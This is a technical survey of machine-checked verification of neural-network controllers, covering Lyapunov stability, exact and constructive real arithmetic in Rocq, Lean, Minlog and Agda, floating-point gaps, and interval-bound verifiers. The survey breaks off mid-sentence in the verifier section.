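# Machine-Checked Verification of Learned Controllers Using Exact Real Arithmetic

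## What has to be proved, and in which arithmetic

A learned controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. Verifying one by machine means proving, in a formal language that a computer can check, that the system stays safe or settles where it should. A proof assistant, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean, Isabelle/HOL, Agda or Imandra, checks the proof. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) report in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that researchers have applied neural networks to systems as different as CERN's cooling towers and advisory systems for pilots.

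Positions, speeds and drug doses are real numbers, and computers cannot store most real numbers in full. Ordinary software uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of most operations. Exact real arithmetic lets a program compute a result to any precision the user requests, with a guaranteed bound on the error. Anyone proving a theorem about a controller has to choose which arithmetic the theorem is about, and that choice affects what an engineer can conclude about the deployed machine.

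### The closed loop

A controller is a function that maps measurements to an action. Here it is a feedforward network with rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each layer takes a list of numbers z, computes Wz + b, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero. The matrix W holds the weights, and the vector b holds constant offsets. The last layer usually omits the replacement. Training fixes W and b for every layer, after which the network is a fixed function N. This function is continuous and made of finitely many pieces, each a linear function plus a constant. The network that Daggitt and colleagues trained to dose the antibiotic vancomycin has five inputs: the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and a single output, the dose.

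The plant is the mathematical model of the physical system. In discrete time it is a rule x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), which gives the next state from the current state x and the action u. In continuous time it is a differential equation x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), which gives the rate of change instead. Putting u = N(x) joins plant and controller into a closed loop, in which each feeds the other:

- discrete time: x(k+1) = g(x(k)), where g(x) = f(x, N(x))
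- continuous time: x′(t) = f(x(t), N(x(t)))

Most applications need a little more than this. A controller often sees a noisy measurement, not the state itself. In a crosswind example that Daggitt and colleagues use, a car drives along a straight road, and the network adjusts the car's velocity based on the current and previous sensor readings of its position. The wind can shift by at most 1 per unit of time, and the sensor error is at most 0.25. The vancomycin example combines discrete and continuous time, since the network picks doses at fixed intervals while the drug concentration changes continuously between them.

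A one-dimensional example is enough to try out the definitions that follow. The plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) doubles any deviation from zero when u(k) = 0. The two-unit ReLU network N(x) = −1.5·max(0, x) + 1.5·max(0, −x) equals −1.5x for every x, so setting u(k) = N(x(k)) gives the closed loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k).

### Stability and safety

An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop never leaves once it is exactly there. It is stable if trajectories that start close enough to it remain close. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) defines this as the condition that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that a trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it for all later time. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if, in addition, all trajectories from some neighbourhood converge to it. Its region of attraction, or basin of attraction,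 is the set of all starting states from which trajectories converge to it.

Safety is a different property from convergence to an equilibrium. A trajectory can pass through a forbidden state on its way to the equilibrium, and a car can stay on the road forever without settling anywhere. Safety proofs usually use an invariant, a condition on the state that, once true, stays true at all later times. If an invariant holds at the start and rules out every forbidden state, the system is safe for unlimited time.

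In discrete time, checking a single step is enough. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) works through the case x(k+1) = a·x(k) with |a| ≤ 1 and the interval from −r to r. If |x(k)| ≤ r, then |x(k+1)| = |a|·|x(k)| ≤ |x(k)| ≤ r, and induction on k covers every later step. The one-dimensional loop above is this case with a = 0.5.

For stability the standard tool is a Lyapunov function. This is a continuous function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. With the equilibrium at 0, the last condition reads, for every x ≠ 0:

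- discrete time: V(g(x)) − V(x) < 0
- continuous time: ∇V(x) · f(x, N(x)) < 0, where ∇V is the gradient of V

If V is only required not to increase (≤ in place of <), the equilibrium is stable but trajectories need not converge to it. Neither condition requires solving the equations of motion. In the one-dimensional loop, V(x) = x² works because V(g(x)) − V(x) = 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x².

For a neural controller, the inequality usually holds only near the equilibrium, and the shape of the region where it holds matters. If it is proved only on a box, a trajectory can leave the box while V is still falling, and nothing is known outside it. A trajectory cannot leave a closed and bounded sublevel set {x : V(x) ≤ c} if the inequality holds on the whole set, because leaving would require V to rise above c. The set is therefore invariant and lies inside the region of attraction.

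Doll and Shames prove one Lyapunov theorem in Lean that covers discrete time, continuous time and hybrid systems, which mix smooth motion with jumps. Their proof is almost entirely about sublevel sets of V and never uses continuity of the motion. Continuous time also requires a proof that the differential equation has a solution for all time, whereas a discrete trajectory exists because a program can compute it step by step. As of July 2026, mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, had no general result of that kind, so they could not give a complete proof of stability for equilibria of differential equations.

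A Lyapunov function V is also a certificate, meaning data from an untrusted program that lets a simpler program check its answer. Finding V may take a long search, but checking it means checking inequalities. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a loop that alternates between the two tasks. A learner trains a network on sample states to serve as V. Then an SMT solver, an automatic tool that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, looks for a state where the conditions fail. Any such state becomes a new training sample. The loop ends when the solver shows that no such state exists, so the result still depends on the solver being correct.

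### What a proof assistant checks

In Lean and Rocq, every statement is a type, in the programming sense, and a proof is a term of that type. A small part of the proof assistant, called the kernel, checks a proof mechanically by confirming that the term has the type. The kernel has to be trusted. Users rarely write the terms by hand. They give commands called tactics, which reduce the current goal to simpler ones and build the term in the background. *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022) explains that in Coq the kernel checks the finished term at the end, so a faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted.

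For the same reason, it does not matter who wrote the proof. According to the 2022 work, complicated proofs may take months to formalise. In 2026, Mejari and colleagues wrote their Lean code with the help of the AI assistant Claude Code and spent their own effort reviewing the statements.

A theorem's statement needs review because the kernel checks only the proof, not whether the statement is the intended one. A small change to a definition can make a wrong claim provable. Lean's conventions can also surprise a reader. Division by zero gives zero, for example, so Mejari and colleagues had to add the hypothesis that a certain denominator is not zero, because their claim was false without it. A proof can also rest on axioms, which are statements the kernel accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and a reader of a controller proof should check that list first.

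A simulation gives much weaker evidence than a proof because it follows a finite number of trajectories for a finite time, and a failure may lie between two of the starting points. A numerical verifier gives stronger evidence than a simulation by bounding the network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. In the crosswind example, it has to check that the network's output y satisfies |y + 2s − p| < 1.25 whenever the current sensor reading s and the previous reading p both lie between −3.25 and 3.25. An answer of "safe" covers infinitely many inputs, but it concerns only the network and comes from a large program that usually computes in floating point.

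Other automatic tools track the network and the plant together. According to Daggitt and colleagues, these tools can rarely give guarantees for more than a few hundred steps. A proof by induction can cover any number of steps.

### Three versions of one network

People use the word "network" for three different objects, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

The exact network is the function N over the real numbers. Each weight in the stored file is a floating-point number, which is exactly equal to some fraction, and N multiplies and adds these fractions without rounding. If the inputs to a ReLU network are fractions, its outputs are too. Daggitt and colleagues rely on a related fact in Agda. Its standard library has no standard real numbers, so they translate reals to rationals, which is sound as long as the network contains no operation such as tanh.

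For a region of inputs, the verifier computes a lower and an upper limit that should enclose every value of N on that region. The enclosure is valid for the exact network if the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Ordinary code rounds to the nearest floating-point number instead, which can leave a true value just outside the limits.

The floating-point network is the code that runs on the device. It rounds after most operations, and its output can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. For hand-written controllers, Rouhling (2018), in *Formal Proofs for Control and Robotics*, similarly distinguishes the ideal system, the discrete system with exact computation, and the real system with floating-point arithmetic. Rounding can change which theorems are true. If it shifts each action in the one-dimensional loop by at most e, the interval from −r to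 r is still invariant for every r ≥ 2e, but the state may never settle at zero.

| Approach | What the result is about | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run a numerical verifier and stop there | The exact network, but as a computed answer and not a theorem | The verifier's code and rounding, and the closed loop |
| Import the verifier's answer into a proof assistant as an axiom | The closed loop with any function that meets the specification | Whether the exact network meets it |
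| Write the network out in the proof assistant and check the bounds there | The exact network | Whether the deployed code behaves like it |
| Run the controller itself in exact real arithmetic | The exact controller, which is also the program that runs | Speed, sensors and hardware |
| Prove facts about the rounded program | The floating-point network | Whether the device rounds as the model assumes |

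### From hand-written to learned controllers

Formal proofs about control began with hand-written controllers. In 2015 Anand and Knepper published ROSCoq, a Coq framework for robot programs. It uses constructive reals, in which each number comes with a rule for approximating it, so users can run the programs they have proved correct. In the same year Ricketts, Malecha and colleagues verified two quadcopter modules in Coq, one limiting velocity and one limiting altitude, and flew both on a real quadcopter (*Towards Verification of Hybrid Systems in a Foundational Proof Assistant*).

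Work on general stability theorems has instead used classical reals, which Coq's standard library introduces by axioms and which cannot be run as programs. *A Formal Proof in Coq of LaSalle's Invariance Principle* (Cohen and Rouhling, 2017) covers cases where V never rises along trajectories in a closed, bounded and invariant set but may stay level. It proves that every trajectory starting in the set approaches the part where V's rate of change is zero. The development is about 1,250 lines long, with about 250 on the principle itself. Cohen and Rouhling tried to stay constructive where they could, but they needed classical reasoning at several points, including the step that a bounded monotonic function has a limit.

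In *A Formal Proof in Coq of a Control Function*, Rouhling (2018) then applied the principle to an inverted pendulum, a weighted pole, mounted on a moving cart, that a controller has to swing upright. The controller and its paper proof dated from 2000, and formalising the proof exposed mistakes in it. One was a missing constant, and another was circular reasoning. The proof assumed that V falls in order to show that the state stays in a certain set, but V falls only while the controller's formula is well defined, and the formula is well defined only while the state stays in that set. Rouhling repaired the proof, and the theorem still holds.

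One gap remained because of the arithmetic. Rouhling assumed that the pendulum's equations have unique solutions, because the only Coq proof of the relevant theorem that Rouhling knew of used constructive reals, while the pendulum proof used classical ones. Devadze, Magron and Streif (2020), in *Computer-assisted proofs for Lyapunov stability via Sums of Squares certificates*, returned to constructive analysis and combined it with certificates that show a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

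Daggitt and colleagues report that earlier attempts to write out trained neural networks inside Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra all had trouble scaling and supported only three kinds of operation. Teuber and colleagues used a different method to obtain guarantees that hold for unlimited time, but they joined the network's part of the argument to the plant's part with a pen-and-paper proof.

In August 2026, Daggitt and colleagues used the specification language Vehicle to make that connection inside proof assistants. They proved the crosswind car safe for unlimited time in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and the vancomycin controller in Rocq. To their knowledge, the vancomycin proof is the first of its kind for a continuous plant in a general-purpose proof assistant.

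The proof uses constructive arithmetic only in part. The exported specification uses reals that Daggitt and colleagues describe as constructive, but the calculus comes from MathComp Analysis, which *Formalisation Tools for Classical Analysis* (Rouhling, 2019) presents as a library for classical analysis. The network appears in Rocq only as an unknown function, and its safety property is an axiom based on a result from the numerical verifier Marabou. Daggitt and colleagues expect that checkable proofs from verifiers could later replace that axiom.

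## Choosing a representation of the real numbers

The states, weights and actions of a closed loop can be rational numbers, real algebraic numbers, constructive reals or classical reals. Arithmetic is exact in all four, but they differ in which numbers they include, what a program can determine about those numbers, and which steps are allowed in a proof.

A rational number is a ratio of two integers. A real algebraic number is a real root of a nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, such as √2. A constructive real is a sequence of rational numbers together with a rule for how fast it converges. Classical reals are the real numbers of an ordinary mathematics textbook, where every number is either zero or not zero, even if no one can determine which.

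| Numbers | Where they occur | Can a program decide whether x = y? | Do √2 and e exist? | Can a controller switch at a threshold? | Can a program compute values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Vehicle's export to Agda | Yes | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Real algebraic | Imandra | Yes | Only √2 | Yes | Yes |
| Constructive | Minlog; the Rocq libraries CoRN and cAERN | No | Both | Only away from the threshold | Yes, to any precision |
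| Classical | Lean's Mathlib, MathComp Analysis in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL | No, but a proof may assume that x = y or x ≠ y | Both | Yes | Not from the definition alone |

### Rational and algebraic numbers

Fractions are enough for much of the work with ReLU networks, since such a network turns fractions into fractions. A program can compare two fractions by cross-multiplying. The Agda proof for the crosswind car needs little more than arithmetic, comparisons and induction, and fractions support all of these.

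The rational numbers lack properties that proofs in analysis rely on. The function 1/(x² − 2) is continuous at every rational number between 0 and 2, because no rational number squares to 2, yet it has no upper bound there. A proof over the rationals therefore cannot use the fact that a continuous function on a closed and bounded interval is bounded, and general stability proofs use facts of this kind. Many plants also move from rational to irrational states immediately. For example, a drug concentration that decays exponentially between doses involves powers of e, and e^q is irrational for every nonzero rational q.

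Imandra allows more numbers. Daggitt and colleagues explain that it reasons about reals using the theory of real closed fields, in which every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. For calculation it uses the real algebraic numbers, for which equality is still decidable. To test whether x and y are equal, a program can find a polynomial that has x − y as a root and use its coefficients to calculate a minimum distance between zero and any nonzero root. It can then approximate x − y closely enough to determine whether it is zero. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (Osinenko, 2025) uses this decidability to construct approximately optimal control laws.

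Imandra's standard libraries have no exponentials, logarithms, limits or derivatives. Daggitt and colleagues suggest adding exponentials and logarithms as fast-converging sequences of fractions with a computable rate of convergence, which would make their values constructive reals.

### Constructive reals and continuous functions

In Minlog, the proof assistant that Devadze, Magron and Streif use, a real number x consists of a sequence of fractions a(0), a(1), a(2), … and a function M, called the modulus. They must satisfy

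|a(n) − a(m)| ≤ 2^(−p) whenever n ≥ M(p) and m ≥ M(p).

To approximate x to within 2^(−p), a program computes M(p) and then the fraction a(M(p)). For √2, let a(n) be the largest multiple of 2^(−n) whose square is at most 2. The sequence begins 1, 1, 1.25, 1.375. From position p onwards, every term is less than 2^(−p) below √2, so M(p) = p is a valid modulus.

CoRN uses a variant that takes the requested precision as input. *Certified Exact Transcendental Real Number Computation in Coq* (O'Connor, 2008) represents a real as a function x from positive rational numbers to rational numbers, with |x(ε₁) − x(ε₂)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ for all ε₁ and ε₂, so no separate modulus is needed. *Some Essential Constructive Foundations for Systems and Control* (Osinenko, 2026) adopts the same definition. Osinenko's reason is that engineers can use a feedback law, trajectory or invariant set only if someone can compute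 it, so a proof that one exists should include a way to approximate it.

A continuous function also needs data. In Minlog, a function f on an interval with rational endpoints consists of three things:

- an approximation map h, which takes a fraction a and a number n and returns a fraction h(a, n)
- a modulus of convergence α for the sequence h(a, 0), h(a, 1), …, which must work for every fraction a in the interval
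- a modulus of continuity ω, such that |a − b| ≤ 2^(−ω(p)+1) implies |h(a, n) − h(b, n)| ≤ 2^(−p)

Devadze and colleagues work through x² on the interval from 0 to 2. The approximation map is h(a, n) = a². It is exact and does not depend on n, so α(p) = 0. The modulus of continuity is ω(p) = p + 3. To check it, take two fractions a and b in the interval with |a − b| ≤ 2^(−(p+3)+1) = 2^(−p−2). Since a + b is at most 4,

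|a² − b²| = |a − b|·(a + b) ≤ 2^(−p−2)·4 = 2^(−p).

To apply f to a real x, given by a sequence a of fractions with modulus M, Minlog forms the sequence h(a(n), n) and gives it the modulus max(α(p+2), M(ω(p+1) − 1)). For squaring, this modulus is M(p + 3). For example, computing the square of √2 to within 1/8 means taking p = 3. The rule then gives term 6 of the sequence for √2, which is 90/64. Its square is about 1.978, well within 1/8 of 2.

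The interval matters because the slope of x² grows without limit, so no single modulus of continuity works on the whole line. O'Connor's solution first approximates x roughly, uses the result to find a bound c on |x|, and then squares x on the interval from −c to c. This requires two approximations of x unless a suitable bound is already known. A controller proof often has one because it restricts the state to some region.

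Different sequences can represent the same real number. For example, 0, 0, 0, … and 1, 1/2, 1/4, … both represent zero. CoRN therefore defines its own equality relation, and users must prove that a function respects this relation before they can replace its argument with an equal one (Krebbers and Spitters, 2011, *Type classes for efficient exact real arithmetic in Coq*). Merging all equivalent sequences into one object would avoid this work, but then the usual proof that Cauchy sequences of reals converge no longer works constructively. *Formalizing the Real Numbers in Homotopy Type Theory with Cubical Agda* (2026) avoids this problem by defining the numbers and their equality together, which Cubical Agda supports directly.

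### Why no program can test for zero

Two constructive reals with sequences a and b and moduli M and N are equal in Minlog if |a(M(p+1)) − b(N(p+1))| ≤ 2^(−p) for every p. A program that checks p = 1, 2, 3, … eventually finds a failure if the numbers differ, but runs forever if they are equal.

No program can decide whether an arbitrary constructive real equals zero. Given any computer program P, define a(n) = 2^(−k) if P stops at some step k ≤ n, and a(n) = 0 otherwise. This sequence is a constructive real with modulus M(p) = p, and running P for n steps gives a(n). The real equals zero exactly when P never stops, so a general test for zero would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. The same example shows that no program can decide whether a constructive real is positive.

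Equality of real numbers is undecidable, meaning that no single program can take any two reals and correctly answer whether they are equal. Particular equalities can still be proved. For example, a proof assistant can check a proof that √2·√2 = 2.

If x < y, a program can still confirm it in finite time, so the relation is semi-decidable. In *Extracting efficient exact real number computation from proofs in constructive type theory*, Konečný, Park and Thies (2022) also derive a test that takes any tolerance ε > 0 and reports either x < y + ε or y < x + ε. At least one of these is always true, so a program can test both in parallel and stop at the first success. When both are true, the answer can depend on which sequences represent x and y. Konečný and colleagues call this behaviour nondeterministic, and their type system tracks it.

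In root finding, a proof can work around the missing test. An equilibrium of a one-dimensional closed loop solves g(x) − x = 0. Ordinary bisection tests the function's sign at the midpoint, but the test never finishes if the midpoint is the root. Konečný and colleagues instead verify a method that tests the sign at the points one third and two thirds of the way along the interval. If the function goes from negative to positive and has only one root, then it is negative at the left point or positive at the right one. The program tests both cases in parallel until one succeeds, then discards a third of the interval.

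### ReLU is computable, but a threshold is not

ReLU can be computed without determining the sign of its input. Although max(x, 0) is x or 0 depending on the sign, these two values are almost equal when x is near zero, which is where the sign is hard to determine.

A program can compute max(a, 0) exactly for any fraction a, and two outputs never differ by more than their inputs do. In Minlog's format, this gives the approximation map h(a, n) = max(a, 0) with α(p) = 0 and ω(p) = p + 1. Applying the function to a real x, represented by a sequence of fractions a(n), produces the sequence max(a(n), 0), and the program never decides whether x is positive.

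Konečný and colleagues construct the maximum of two reals x and y as a limit. For each n, the program uses the tolerant test to establish that x > y − 2^(−n) or that y > x − 2^(−n). It returns x in the first case and y in the second, so the result is within 2^(−n) of the maximum. The limit is independent of the representation, even though individual choices may depend on it.

A ReLU network is computable because it combines such steps with multiplication by constants and addition. If the absolute values of the weights in every row of a layer's weight matrix W add up to at most 2^k, the layer magnifies the largest difference between corresponding inputs by at most 2^k. It therefore needs inputs correct to at most p + k binary places to produce p correct places. Adding the values of k over all layers gives a modulus for the network that holds for all real inputs.

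No program can compute, for every real x, the action of a controller that outputs −1 when x ≥ 0 and +1 when x < 0. Given zero as the sequence 0, 0, 0, …, the program would have to produce an approximation near −1 after reading finitely many terms. Some tiny negative number has a sequence that starts with the same terms, so the program would produce the same approximation for that number, although the correct action is +1. The same problem arises for any function with a jump, because every computable function on the constructive reals is continuous. Konečný and colleagues give the sign function and rounding to the nearest integer as further examples.

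Code with an if-statement still runs on a real device, because a sensor reading is a fraction and comparing fractions is easy. It is harder to relate the action to the exact state, because an arbitrarily small measurement error near the threshold can reverse the action. A proof can handle this by excluding the threshold from the controller's domain or by replacing the jump with a steep continuous ramp. If it uses the tolerant test instead, it must show that the closed loop behaves well under both actions wherever the test may give either answer.

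Controllers that choose the best of several actions have the same problem when two actions tie. Osinenko's 2025 paper cites a case in which a controller that optimised its action at every step lost stability because the optimum was not unique. His constructive replacement is a proof that for every ε > 0 there is a control law whose cost is within ε of the best possible, provided that all candidate laws share bounds on their size and slope.

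### A controller with two neurons

A small example brings these definitions together. The plant is x(k+1) = (6/5)x(k) + u(k), so without control any deviation from zero grows by a fifth at each step. The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden units:

u = −(7/10)·max(x, 0) + (9/10)·max(−x, 0)

For x ≥ 0 only the first unit is active, and the next state is (6/5)x − (7/10)x = x/2. For x ≤ 0 only the second is active, and the next state is (6/5)x − (9/10)x = 3x/10. With g(x) for the next state and V(x) = x² as the Lyapunov function, the claim is that V falls to at most a quarter of its value at every step:

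V(g(x)) ≤ V(x)/4 for every real x.

A textbook proof has two cases. If x ≥ 0, then V(g(x)) = x²/4. If x ≤ 0, then V(g(x)) = 9x²/100, which is at most x²/4. Constructively, this proof looks invalid, because no program can decide which case applies to a given x.

The case split is nevertheless allowed, because the goal is a non-strict inequality. Such an inequality is stable under double negation, meaning that proving it cannot be false is enough to prove it. To see why, let D = V(x)/4 − V(g(x)), with sequence d and modulus L. In Minlog, D ≥ 0 means that 0 ≤ d(L(p)) + 2^(−p) for every p. Each of these conditions compares fractions, so a program can decide it. Suppose we have shown only that D ≥ 0 cannot be false. If the condition failed at some p, D ≥ 0 would be false, which is impossible. Because each condition is decidable, it therefore holds for every p, so D ≥ 0 is true.

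It remains to show that D ≥ 0 cannot be false. If it were false, then x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 would both be false, because each implies D ≥ 0. But they cannot both be false. Let a and M be the sequence and modulus of x. If a(M(p)) > 2^(−p) for some p, then x is positive, so x ≥ 0. If there is no such p, then a(M(p)) ≤ 2^(−p) for every p, which is what x ≤ 0 means. So D ≥ 0 cannot be false, and it is therefore true.

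Another proof avoids the case split. Let r = max(x, 0) and s = max(−x, 0), so x = r − s and rs = 0. Then g(x) = r/2 − 3s/10, and expanding the squares gives D = (4/25)s², which is never negative. The identity rs = 0 is clear for rational x and extends to all real x because both sides are continuous.

Strict inequalities need more. A Lyapunov function must be positive away from the equilibrium, and in Minlog a proof that a number is positive has to supply a p for which the number is at least 2^(−p). This p is called a witness. A case split of the kind above cannot produce one, since it shows only that something cannot be false. Here the witness comes from the distance between the state and zero:

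- if |x| > 2^(−p), then V(x) > 2^(−2p)
- if |x| > 2^(−p), then V(x) − V(g(x)) ≥ (3/4)x² > 2^(−2p−1)

The function p ↦ 2p is thus a witness for the positivity of V, and p ↦ 2p + 1 for its decrease. Devadze and colleagues prove that if η is a witness function for rational inputs, then η(p) + 2 works for all real inputs, so it is enough to find η for the rationals. TU Chemnitz's *conformlog*, a Minlog library for control theory, includes such proofs of positivity and a Lyapunov stability theorem for discrete-time systems.

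Some proofs show that a witness exists without identifying it. Krebbers and Spitters describe a lemma in Coq's standard library that finds one by trying 0, 1, 2, … in turn, using the existence proof only to guarantee that the search ends. O'Connor instead stores a fraction between 0 and x in every proof that x is positive, because computing 1/x or ln x requires such a fraction.

### What exact evaluation costs

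Every floating-point weight is a binary fraction, a whole number times a power of two. The weights 7/10 and 9/10 are not, so a trained network stored in floating point cannot contain them. In 32-bit floating point, a common storage format for networks, the nearest number to 7/10 is 11,744,051/2^24, which is too small by about 1.2 × 10^(−8). With this weight, a positive state shrinks to 41,943,041/83,886,080 of its value, slightly more than half. The claim that V falls to at most a quarter is then false, but it holds with 251/1000 in place of 1/4. A theorem about the stored network therefore has to use the stored fractions, and its bounds need some slack.

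These fractions have many digits, and exact arithmetic keeps all of them. Krebbers and Spitters represent binary fractions as n·2^e with whole numbers n and e of any size. Multiplying two of them multiplies the values of n and adds the values of e. Suppose every input of a network is a multiple of 2^(−r) and every weight and offset is a multiple of 2^(−q). The outputs are then multiples of

- 2^(−(r+q)) after one layer
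- 2^(−(r+2q)) after two layers
- 2^(−(r+Lq)) after L layers

ReLU adds no digits, and a wider layer adds only a few before the binary point. With q = 30, the three weight matrices of a network like the vancomycin controller add 90 binary places, which a computer handles easily.

Feedback takes more computation because each step runs the network on the previous result. When the two-neuron loop with the stored weight starts from x = 1, the denominator of its state grows by a factor of 83,886,080 per step, or about 26 binary digits. After 100 steps the exact state is a fraction whose denominator has more than 2,600 binary digits, although the state is about 2^(−100).

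O'Connor encountered the same growth in CoRN and added an operation called compress. To approximate x to within ε, compress computes x to within ε/2 and replaces the result with a simpler fraction at most ε/2 away. This changes only the representation of the real number, so a user can insert compress anywhere without affecting a proof. He reports that using it liberally often speeds up calculations dramatically. Krebbers and Spitters later made the basic operations about 100 times faster by using binary fractions, approximate division and the processor's own integers. But users then have to trust Coq's virtual machine, a faster evaluator whose implementation nobody had formally verified.

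The choice of modulus also affects how much precision the computation uses. In the two-neuron loop, the slope of g is never more than 1/2, so errors shrink at each step. But a program that assembles a modulus from the loop's parts adds the slopes 6/5, 7/10 and 9/10, and gets a bound of 2.8 on error growth per step. It then uses about one and a half extra binary digits per step, or roughly 150 for 100 steps. Proving the 1/2 bound once and using it as the modulus removes these extra digits.

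Konečný and colleagues timed programs that Rocq generated from their proofs, running them on a laptop. Computing √2 to a million binary digits took 0.72 seconds, the same as hand-written code in the Haskell library AERN. Computing max(0, π − π), which is a ReLU evaluated at its kink, took 16.8 seconds for a million digits, compared with 16.2 for the hand-written code and 1.59 for iRRAM, a fast C++ library. Finding the root of x − 0.5 to a thousand digits took 3.57 seconds, compared with 0.03 in iRRAM. A controller would need far fewer digits than these tests computed, but it would have to compute them at every control step.

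### Constructive libraries and classical ones

CoRN grew out of a constructive proof that every non-constant complex polynomial has a root, according to *Formalization of Filter-Method Construction for Real Numbers in Coq* (2026). It builds the reals from fractions inside Rocq, so every operation is a program that Rocq can run and comes with a proof that it is correct. CoRN also proves that any two structures satisfying its axioms for the reals are equivalent.

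cAERN, the library of Konečný and colleagues, does not construct the reals. It states axioms for them, and when Rocq turns a proof into a Haskell program, it replaces the basic operations with calls to AERN. The resulting programs are fast, but their correctness depends on AERN. cAERN also allows classical reasoning about statements that have no computational content. For the two-neuron controller, this makes the split into x < 0, x = 0 and x > 0 available immediately, with no argument about double negation. Konečný and colleagues also provide a rule for carrying suitable theorems over from classical reals, though Rocq cannot fully check that a user applies it correctly.

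*Formalizing Hyperspaces and Operations on Subsets of Polish Spaces* (2024), a later paper in the same line of work, adds axioms, including a continuity principle that Konečný and colleagues had named as a future extension. Their 2022 version does not assume this principle, so every theorem proved constructively in it is also true in classical mathematics.

In a classical library, the threshold controller is an ordinary function and every case split is allowed. Mathlib's *Real numbers from Cauchy sequences* defines a real as an equivalence class of Cauchy sequences of rational numbers. The definition includes no modulus, so it gives no rule for how far to go in a sequence to reach a given precision. Mathematical Components lists the three axioms that MathComp Analysis relies on. Under the first two, functions with equal values are equal and equivalent propositions are equal. The third yields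 an object from any proof that one exists, even if the proof gives no way to find it. Isabelle/HOL has classical logic built in.

A classical theorem about a network can still be useful for the deployed code, but its connection to that code has to be proved separately. *TorchLean* (2026), a Lean framework for neural networks, separates theorems over the reals from the 32-bit arithmetic of the deployed network. It links the two by bounding the total error by a sum of terms, including the approximation error over the reals and the error from representing the parameters.

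Rocq's standard type of real numbers is harder to classify. Daggitt and colleagues translate Vehicle's reals to those of MathComp Analysis, which they describe as compatible with "the constructive definition" in Rocq's standard library. That library contains two types of reals. CReal consists of constructive Cauchy sequences, while R is the type most users mean by Rocq's reals. The file Rdefinitions defines R as a type of Dedekind cuts, where a real is a function that returns, for every fraction q, whether q lies below it.

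Rocq's *Library Stdlib.Reals.ClassicalDedekindReals* states the axioms behind these cuts:

- *sig_forall_dec*: if each of the statements P(0), P(1), P(2), … is decidable, then either there is an n for which P(n) fails, or P(n) holds for all n, and the axiom returns whichever is the case.
- *sig_not_dec*: for every proposition P, the axiom returns either a proof that P is false or a proof that P cannot be false.
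- *functional extensionality*: two functions with equal values everywhere are equal.

No program can implement *sig_forall_dec*, because such a program could solve the halting problem by taking P(n) to mean that a given program has not stopped by step n. Even addition in R depends on this axiom. To add two reals, Rocq converts both to Cauchy sequences, adds those, and converts the sum back to a cut. The last conversion uses *sig_forall_dec* to decide which fractions lie below the sum. The library also provides a function that decides, for any two elements of R, whether the first is smaller than, equal to or larger than the second.

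R is therefore a classical type built on top of a constructive one. Coq's *Library Stdlib.Reals.Raxioms* also refers to "classical reals", and Konečný and colleagues use R as their example of a classical type. The wording of Daggitt and colleagues is defensible only in a weaker sense. Rocq's *Library Stdlib.Reals.ClassicalConstructiveReals* proves that R has all the properties required of constructive reals, along with others such as a total order. So every general theorem about constructive reals also holds for R, but this does not imply that functions on R can be executed.

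Rocq's notation makes it easy to miss that a function may not compute a result. The type {A} + {¬A} normally stands for a program that decides A, but a Coq developer pointed out in a GitHub discussion that this reading becomes doubtful once a file assumes axioms that no program can satisfy. With R, the kernel accepts a definition of the threshold controller as a function that returns true or false, but evaluation stops at the axiom and returns neither value. The command Print Assumptions shows whether a theorem depends on such axioms.

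A proof about the classical reals can still include verified calculation if the calculation uses numbers that Rocq can evaluate. The vancomycin proof calls the CoqInterval library's tactic ten times to prove numerical inequalities about R. The tactic uses numbers of this kind to compute lower and upper bounds, and a theorem in the library guarantees that the true value lies between them.

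## Running a numerical verifier and reading its answer

Exact evaluation gives a controller's action at one state, but a Lyapunov condition covers infinitely many states. A numerical verifier checks such a condition over a whole region. The user supplies a box B of states and a function F, and asks whether F(x) > 0 for every x in B. To check that a Lyapunov function V decreases at each discrete time step, the user sets F(x) = V(x) − V(g(x)), where g combines the plant and the controller.

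The verifier searches for a counterexample, a state in B with F(x) ≤ 0, and returns one of three answers:

- "unsat", or "verified": no counterexample exists
- "sat", or "falsified": a counterexample exists, and the tool usually supplies it
- "unknown": the tool ran out of time, or its bounds were too loose

A verifier is sound if its "verified" answers are always true. It is complete if it always reaches one of the two definite answers, given enough time. Developers often use both words to describe the method in exact arithmetic, but a program that implements the method with rounding may lack either property.

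### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Interval bound propagation passes the box through the network one layer at a time. If a layer's input z lies in a box with centre c and radii r, then Wz + b lies within |W|r of Wc + b in each entry, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. ReLU then replaces negative limits with zero.

Interval arithmetic is fast, but it does not track how quantities depend on each other. For positive states, the two-neuron controller gives the next state (6/5)x − (7/10)x = x/2. On the box from 1 to 1.5, the first term lies between 1.2 and 1.8 and the second between 0.7 and 1.05. Subtracting these intervals gives a range of 0.15 to 1.1, although the true range is 0.5 to 0.75. With V(x) = x², the computed upper bound on V(g(x)) is 1.21, while V(x) can be as low as 1, so the check fails even though V decreases in one step from every state in the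 box.

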